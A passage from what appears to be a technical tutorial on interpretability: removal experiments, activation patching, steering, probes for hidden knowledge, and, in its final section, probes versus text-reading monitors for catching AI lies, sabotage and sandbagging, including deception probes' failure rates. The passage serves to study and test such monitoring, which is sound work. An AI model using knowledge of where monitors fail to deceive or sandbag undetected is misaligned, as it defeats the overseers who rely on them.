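3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until it does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
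4. Pass the projected hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does its task.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose task is to predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
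| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe found phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. The experiment shows little about grammatical relations, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

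The random control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so removing random directions may change them less than removing the directions that were found. A stricter control would also match the average size of the change.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed anything besides the intended property. They gave the model the correct label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word prediction recovered fully when the removed property was coarse part of speech, but only to 74% when it was grammatical relations, so the projection that removed grammatical relations must have removed other information too.

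The result for phrase boundaries comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. In that setting, removing the phrase information from middle layers did the most harm. A removal experiment can therefore only show that a model doesn't need a property after a particular layer and for a particular task.

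### Activation patching, from logits to a score

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input, so that researchers can predict a specific new answer. Makelov and colleagues explain it with two landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in".
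3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the stored one. The later layers compute the answer from this mixture.

The usual measure is the logit difference $m$, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

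It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean preference. The logits below are invented, and the patch is at layer 12, on the last token of the landmark's name. We assume that the logits of other words barely change.

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | $m$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 9.5 | 12.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Patched from the Eiffel Tower | 12.3 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 0.74 |
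| Random change of the same length | 9.4 | 12.2 | −2.8 | 0.03 |
| Patched from the Brandenburg Gate | 9.0 | 9.2 | −0.2 | 0.40 |

The score for the Eiffel Tower patch is $(2.2 + 3.0)/(4.0 + 3.0) = 0.74$. The random change shows that not just any disturbance has this effect. However, the patch from the Brandenburg Gate, which is in Berlin, scores 0.40 without making "Paris" more likely, because it makes "Rome" less likely. More than half of the Eiffel Tower patch's 0.74 could therefore come from erasing the Colosseum. The rise in the logit of "Paris" from 9.5 to 12.3 is the evidence that the Eiffel Tower patch also carries the tower's location, so a report should give both logits as well as their difference.

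One pair of prompts is weak evidence. With many pairs, dividing the average numerator by the average denominator is safer than averaging the ratios, because a pair with nearly equal clean and corrupted scores can produce a very large ratio. Some locations also score 1 for trivial reasons. For example, patching the last position after the last layer always reproduces the clean answer, because the output matrix uses only that activation.

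The researcher can also patch a corrupted hidden state into the clean run. This tests whether the original state is necessary for the answer, whereas restoring it in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. For example, if the model holds two copies of a fact and either is enough, restoring one copy brings back the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it.

### Steering and its controls

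Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model writes its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The team could take $v$ to be the average layer-20 state for false-premise questions minus the average for sound ones. It would then add $\alpha v$ to the layer-20 state for a sound question and see whether the model starts to dispute the premise. With $\alpha = 1$, the shift equals the average gap between the two classes. A much larger $\alpha$ may push the hidden state well outside its usual range.

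Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, which is weaker than showing that it normally does. In the three-number network, adding to $h_2$ changes the answer even though $h_2$ is zero for every real input.

All three interventions need the same kinds of control.

| Intervention | Change of equal size | Unrelated property | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Remove random directions | Remove verb tense, for example | Test the model on ordinary text |
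| Patching | Add a random vector as long as the difference between the two states | Patch from a prompt that differs in another respect | Check answers that should stay the same |
| Steering | Add a random vector of the same length | Add the vector for another property | Check fluency and accuracy on other tasks |

If steering makes the model dispute sound premises but also ruins its arithmetic, the vector may simply be disrupting the model.

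### When a patch opens a new route

Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. To patch from input $A$ into input $B$ along a unit vector $v$, they compute

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

In the three-number network, take $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what an input of 5 gives. This happens even though $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is normally the same for every input. The patch turns the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs into a change in $h_2$, giving it a value it never normally takes. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

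Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, but the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research suggested that it does this by tracking whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second when the two people were introduced. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched.

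Patching such a direction inside the feedforward block of layer 8 removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the two names, but patching the block's entire vector didn't reduce the difference. The next matrix maps at least 2,304 of the vector's 3,072 dimensions to zero, and removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the difference, enough to reverse the preference on average, and still removed 127.5% in the corresponding test.

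Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They applied the test to $h_3$, the direction that obviously carries the signal in the small network. After they dropped the part that the output ignores, only 20% of the effect remained, so the test would reject a correct direction too. This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than unit length. Rescaled to unit length, it gives the full effect, but so does the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction, because both point along $(0,2,1)$. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions.

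The evidence from GPT-2 Small is therefore more important. Wu and colleagues point out that the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find anything. They also note that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as an effect of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components may share a signal, and that three components with this direction's effect would together change the answer.

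The two groups got nearly the same measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, a direction in the residual stream worked 70% of the time and one in the feedforward block 4%. The groups disagree mainly about what an explanation is for. A direction that works on new examples is good enough for controlling the output. To explain what happens on ordinary inputs, it also helps to patch the entire component, and a direction that works where patching the entire component fails deserves suspicion. Wu and colleagues also recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on others, since a direction fitted to one pair of facts may work only for that pair.

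### When later layers repair the damage

An intervention can also make a property look unimportant when the model does use it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The projection removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and later layers can rebuild the property from what is left or from other positions. When the words were hidden, damage to the lower layers was the hardest to repair.

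Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work that found backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component fails. In a made-up example, one attention head adds 3 to a logit difference, and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the logit difference by 0.5 rather than 3. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a property, a team should train new probes on the later layers of the altered run. If the property has returned, the team can remove it there too.

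### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where patching locates a fact is the right place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. To score each location, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", restored the outputs of five neighbouring feedforward blocks at one token, and measured the share of the correct answer's probability that returned. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to change one feedforward matrix so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

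At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the patching score and edit success was −0.13. It was close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching score raised this to 94.8%. There was little for the patching score to predict, because the edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. If edits work almost everywhere, a successful edit is also poor evidence that the fact was stored at that location.

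Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that closely resembled the patching experiment. In that task, the patching score was related to editing success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using the score to choose the layer. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this is because patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of edit that ROME makes, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

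### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect intervention scores may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a network trained to compute exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. The network could be computing "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or it could be checking for "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

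The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that might do the computation. The search found 85 circuits that compute exclusive-or perfectly by themselves, with an average of 536 valid readings as logic gates per circuit. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for their intermediate steps in the network. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether, and all 159 passed the patching test perfectly.

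Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in those models needs to show why.

Any explanation that works on new inputs may be enough to predict or control the model. But a researcher who wants to know which algorithm the model uses should treat a perfect score for one candidate as weak evidence until they have tested others. The best experiment is one where the candidate algorithms predict different outputs, but the standard tests could not tell them apart in this small network.

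### What the benchmarks find

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares many of these techniques on models with up to 8 billion parameters. One part tests methods for finding circuits. It replaces everything outside the proposed circuit with values from another input and measures how much of the model's normal logit difference remains. The error is the average distance from full agreement over many circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect. Random circuits scored about 0.7. On the task with Mary and John, the best methods scored 0.03 or less on all four models. On difficult school science questions, the best result for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18.

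The best methods mostly used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Patching every connection exactly takes far more computation, and it wasn't always better. Exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small (lower is better) but 0.49 on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where a gradient method scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had to run exact patching on fewer examples to limit the computation. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

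The other part tests whether methods can find a particular intermediate variable, such as the carried 1 that a model may represent when it adds 17 and 25. If researchers patch in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the plain dimensions of the hidden state. But even at the best layer, patching the carry gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B. Distributed alignment search reached only 35% in Gemma. This method is also trained directly on the score that the benchmark uses, so a high score doesn't rule out dormant pathways. However, the benchmark mostly tests it on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such pathways less likely.

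*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This second method matched or beat the earlier ones on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B its error was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method. A third team's method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task. Anyone using one of these methods on a new model should therefore test the resulting circuit on that model and compare it with random circuits.

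### When a team can skip this step

Detecting a property, or sorting documents using hidden states as features, doesn't require proof that the model uses what was found. The team should still retest its false-premise probe whenever someone retrains the chatbot, because the probe may rely on a by-product that retraining changes. Someone who wants to edit or steer a model can test the change and its side effects directly, without first finding where the model stores the property.

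An explanation does need an intervention. Suppose the team claims that the chatbot disputes a question because layer 20 represents its premise as false. In the paired questions about Einstein's Nobel Prize, it could patch the activation's component along the probe's direction from the Physics question into the Chemistry question. If the explanation is right, the chatbot should stop disputing the premise and give a year. Changes of equal size in random directions should not have this effect, and answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. The team should repeat the test on pairs that it didn't use to train the probe.

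## Testing whether the model knows more than it says

The false-premise team still has to compare its probe with the chatbot's own answers. The most striking claims about hidden states come from such comparisons, in which the model answers wrongly, or not at all, while a probe picks out the right answer. Researchers often conclude that the model knows more than it says. But the probe has usually been trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the model answers without that extra training.

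### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a formal test. For a question $q$, they collect a set $A$ of correct candidate answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ gives every candidate a number, and the model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

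$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

External methods can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gets a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

The study tested three external methods and one internal method. The first external method used the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for length. The third, called P(True), asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability of the reply that means "correct". The internal method was a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

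One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, though BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", are correct, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. With Gemma 2 9B, the answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the length-adjusted probability two, P(True) five and the probe all eight. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" 8%. $K$ measures only whether correct answers score above wrong ones, so it can be perfect even when the probe gives every candidate less than a 50% chance of being correct.

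In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each, on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the dataset's answer if the model hadn't produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. The probe beat all three external methods in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A hypothetical rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would count as 40%.

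In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not given a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The gain in usable answers was much smaller. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer, 22.0% for a majority vote, and 21.2% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

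The probe may rely partly on style, because its correct and wrong training examples differ in style as well as truth. For each of 2,000 questions, the correct example was a greedy answer that matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature, which makes text more erratic. The dataset answers added at test time have the same tidy wording as the correct examples. Style can't explain everything, since many wrong candidates are tidy names too. Training the same probe on answers without their questions would show how much style explains.

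### Error detectors and what they detect

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's free-form answers were correct. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself. The table gives AUROC for two instruction-tuned models on trivia, on pronouns in sentences that play on gender stereotypes (Winobias), and on mathematics. The output scores are the best from several methods that use token probabilities or P(True).

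| Model and task | Best output score | Probe at the end of the question | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The middle column shows results from before the model has written anything. Even at this point, the probe does far better on Winobias than any output score. This may be because the model tends to fail on sentences that go against a stereotype, and the probe learns from labelled examples to recognise such sentences. It would then predict errors well even if the hidden state didn't contain the right answer.

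Orgad and colleagues checked whether the probes had found a general signal of truth by training them on one of ten datasets and testing them on another. Most scores were above 0.5, although the measure also counted a reversed signal as a success. Overall, the probes scored only slightly better than the best method based on logits. They transferred somewhat between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another. Between other tasks they rarely beat the logits, so a detector trained on trivia may add nothing when users ask about something else.

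In another test, the probe chose among 30 sampled answers, and accuracy rose on all three tasks. Some of the largest gains, of 30 to 40 points, came on questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer. A majority vote fails on those questions by definition, so these gains overstate the benefit on ordinary questions.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that visible features of a freely written answer can predict its correctness better than the model's hidden states. They asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and had two stronger models grade them. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of at least 0.947, against at most 0.837 for the hidden states. Most of the failures were fragments, which are easy to spot. Wrong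 trivia answers are usually less obvious, so this result doesn't refute Orgad and colleagues, but the ten features would be an easy baseline to add to their experiment.

### Searching for truth without labels

An earlier line of work tried to avoid labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. It answers each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the hidden states of the two resulting statements. It then subtracts the average state of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word is present. A linear probe turns the two states into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the statements are true. Training minimises

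$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \big(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2 \Big].$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The loss is zero when the probe assigns a probability of one to one statement in each pair and zero to the other.

Nothing in this formula refers to truth. Suppose every prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks the answer is. Exactly one statement in each pair agrees with Alice, so a probe for her opinion also has zero loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) raised this kind of objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that after the subtraction removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent feature left need not be knowledge. Reversing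 a perfect probe also keeps the loss at zero, so someone still has to determine which side means "true".

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth probes fail under changes as simple as negation. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may respond to the association between the two names, which remains after adding "not". Similarly, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when models answer questions themselves, their hidden states mainly reflect whether they are recalling something from training. When a strong but misleading association led to a false answer, the hidden states largely overlapped with those for true answers, and standard detectors failed.

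### Giving the output the same help

A probe trained on labelled questions learns which hidden states go with correct answers, but also how often each answer is right and what the benchmark counts as correct. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report a case where this may matter. About half the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, have "undetermined" as the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 13 to 27% of the time, while their probes chose it 38 to 51%. The probes were 78 to 89% accurate, compared with 60 to 68% for the model. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides what the model has encoded. But a probe trained on labelled questions of this kind can also learn that "undetermined" is often right, and the model was not given that information.

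Villuri and colleagues measured how much of such a gap between probe and output disappears when the output gets some of the same help as the probe. They gave Qwen3 models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were wrong because of a single change in meaning. They tested each probe on argument structures it hadn't seen in training. They also recorded the margin, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO".

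| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model answered YES every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Its margin was always positive but usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other structures raised accuracy to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, close to the probe's 89.8%. The 8B model scored below the 4B model mainly because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO.

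The hidden states added some information, but much less than the written answers suggest. For the 4B model, the probe was right on 52 of the 82 questions that the model got wrong. The probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, which implies that it was wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right.

These results do not show that the gap in *Inside-Out* would also disappear. A new threshold can't change $K$, which depends only on the order of the candidates. P(True) already uses the model's logits. Recalling an obscure record label is also a different task from checking an argument.

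However, P(True) may have been a weak baseline because of its format. Gekhman and colleagues had the model reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues used arbitrary letters like these, the 4B model's margin fell to an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked nearly everything backwards. P(True) clearly didn't fail like that in *Inside-Out*, where it was the best external method, but it might have done better with "yes" and "no". It would be easy to rerun the comparison with those words.

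A claim of hidden knowledge should hold up against five opponents:

- **Better prompting.** Villuri and colleagues tried worked examples and extended reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues asked the model to check its answers, but their main comparisons include no worked examples for that task.
- **Repeated sampling.** Both of those groups compared the probe with a majority vote when choosing an answer. Villuri and colleagues did not.
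- **Answer probabilities.** All three studies used them.
- **Training on the same labels.** Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold. Gekhman and colleagues gave the labels only to the probe.
- **Fine-tuning.** None of the three fine-tuned the model on the probe's labelled examples, which would show whether it can learn to give the answers itself.

The fairest version of the fourth opponent fits the same kind of probe to the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) did this for three models that process images. They asked the models, for example, whether an image contained a blue sphere, and trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image. Probes on the hidden states could predict nearly all of them. Probes on the two logits for "Yes" and "No" could predict mainly what affects the answer, such as noise in the image. With more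 logits, the probes could also predict the sphere's material and size, which the question never mentioned, and to some degree the other objects. The gap between the hidden states and the output may therefore be considerably smaller when the output probe uses twenty logits instead of two.

### Reasoning models

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its output might reveal more of the information in its hidden states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning, on four sets of factual questions. The researchers trained a linear probe on 10,000 labelled trivia questions to predict whether an answer would be correct, using the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. They compared the probe's predictions with the model's stated confidence, from 1 to 100.

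On EntityQuestions, the dataset Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from, Qwen was right 26.7% of the time. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 53 points on average, while the probe's estimates differed by 1.4. Access to labels could explain much of that improvement, because anyone who knows the model's accuracy can correct for overconfidence. But the probe also had a higher AUROC, 0.913 against 0.812, and rescaling the stated confidence wouldn't close that gap.

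Even so, the probe was poor at choosing among ten answers to the same question. Its AUROC within a question was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer came up, and its choices were about as accurate as a majority vote. Xi and colleagues note that Servedio and colleagues also found hidden states only weakly useful for picking the correct answer from a model's own samples (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025).

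A probe can do well overall and badly within each question. In an invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. The probe is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90. Within either question its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives all the answers the same score.

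This is a reason to take *Inside-Out* seriously, since $K$ compares only answers to the same question, and Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on pairs of such answers. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on individual answers, which rewards the probe for recognising easy questions, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. They also agree that the practical benefit is small, as the probe in *Inside-Out* beat a majority vote by less than two points.

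Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned a base version of Qwen to state the probe's score as its confidence. On questions unlike those in training, the average error in its stated confidence fell from 54 points to 11, so the model could learn to express much of the probe's signal in text. Some methods for training smaller models also use a probe's predictions as targets when the probe is more accurate than the model it reads.

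### What "knows" may mean

Even a probe that beats all five baselines may be measuring how hard a question is for any model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Another model's states worked about as well as its own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics.

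The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so Ashuach and colleagues also looked separately at the questions where only one was right. On these, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's states for factual questions and none for mathematics. The selection probably exaggerates the advantage. A probe that uses Llama's states to predict whether Qwen will be right may partly detect whether Llama will be right, and on these questions Qwen's result is always the opposite. Still, the advantage suggests that on factual questions the hidden states contain some information specific to the model.

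The word "knows" can therefore mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A labelled probe is right more often than the written answer | Correct answers can be decoded from the hidden states with labelled data |
| It also beats the output scores after training on the same labels | The hidden states make correctness easier to read than these outputs do |
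| It also beats probes on other models' hidden states | Some of the signal is specific to this model |
| A better prompt gets the right answer | The model can give the answer when asked in this way |
| Changing the decoded part changes the answer as predicted | The model can use this part in answering |

The false-premise team can now make the comparison it was missing (the numbers are again invented). It asks the chatbot whether each of the 600 users' questions rests on a false premise, and the yes-or-no replies are right 57% of the time. The probe is right 70% of the time, but this 13-point gap doesn't establish that the chatbot knows about false premises it doesn't mention. Most of the gap disappears when the team uses the probe's training questions to fit a threshold to the margin between "yes" and "no", which raises the accuracy of the chatbot's answers to 68%. Only the probe is right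 on 70 questions and only the margin is right on 58, which leaves a gap of 2 points with a standard error of about 1.9. The team can say that false premises can be decoded from layer 20 with labelled data, but it has no good evidence that they are easier to detect there than in the chatbot's output probabilities.

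## Comparing internal monitors with a reader of the text

So far the false-premise team has compared its probe with the words of the questions and with the chatbot's own output. In practice, the team could instead use a second language model that reads the conversation and reports anything suspicious. This reader cannot see the chatbot's hidden states, but it has its own knowledge of the world and needs no labelled examples. Researchers have compared probes with such readers for detecting lies, sabotage, misuse and planted behaviours. Which does better depends largely on what the text reveals and how much text there is.

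### The terms of a fair contest

Both monitors should run on the same cases at the same false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a high rate is impractical because false alarms would overwhelm the more expensive checks that follow.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false-positive rate. In an invented example, one monitor ranks 80% of deceptive replies above every honest one and can't distinguish the other 20% from honest replies. A second monitor ranks every deceptive reply above 90% of the honest ones but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. At a 1% false-positive rate, the first catches about 80% of the deceptive replies and the second catches none.

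The text reader also needs a good prompt. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, asking it for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 worked significantly better at low false-positive rates than asking for a yes or no.

A team that already has a text reader needs to know what the probe would add to it. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, compared a monitor that sees a deception probe's output at each token with one that does not. The black-to-white boost is the difference in performance:

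$$\text{boost} = M(\text{transcript and probe scores}) - M(\text{transcript}),$$

where $M$ is the monitor's score on the chosen measure. It estimates the added value of the hidden states, provided that the text monitor is close to the best one available. They describe the boosts from existing probes as "weak but encouraging".

A probe's score on its own doesn't predict how much it will add to a reader of the text. Suppose that, out of 100 deceptive replies, the reader catches 80 and the probe catches 70. If all 70 are among the 80, the probe adds nothing. If 15 of them are replies the reader missed, flagging a reply whenever either monitor does could catch 95. But this could also nearly double the false-positive rate. Both thresholds would have to rise to bring that rate back down, which would make the gain smaller.

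A gain also doesn't show that the information was missing from the text, because the reader may have overlooked it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats such a gain as limited predictive value, not as evidence of a "privileged or causal state" inside the model.

### Near-perfect scores for deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They used simple training data, such as responses given under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

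They still consider this performance insufficient for a robust defence. One reason to agree is that when deception is rare, most alarms are false, as with the rare feature in the blind test of labels. In a made-up example where 100 of a service's million daily replies are deceptive, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to ordinary chat. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Parrack and colleagues that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. A service with many users who write stories would therefore have a higher rate.

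Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example paired a factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probe was trained to classify which instruction the model had received. Its average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. On questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it could otherwise state correctly, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than lies. Gemma is much smaller than the Llama model, which may explain part of the difference.

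Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the hidden states contained a usable signal, but it was hard to find one probe that worked on every dataset. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. Matching the instruction to the type of deception raised the average to 0.797. They chose the best match for each dataset by its test score, so 0.797 is an upper estimate of what a team could achieve if it had to choose in advance.

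### A small judge against the probes

A competition in July 2026 tested both approaches on the same lies. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, has published a retrospective. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, detectors could use the conversation, the suspect model's answers to further questions, and a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's internals.

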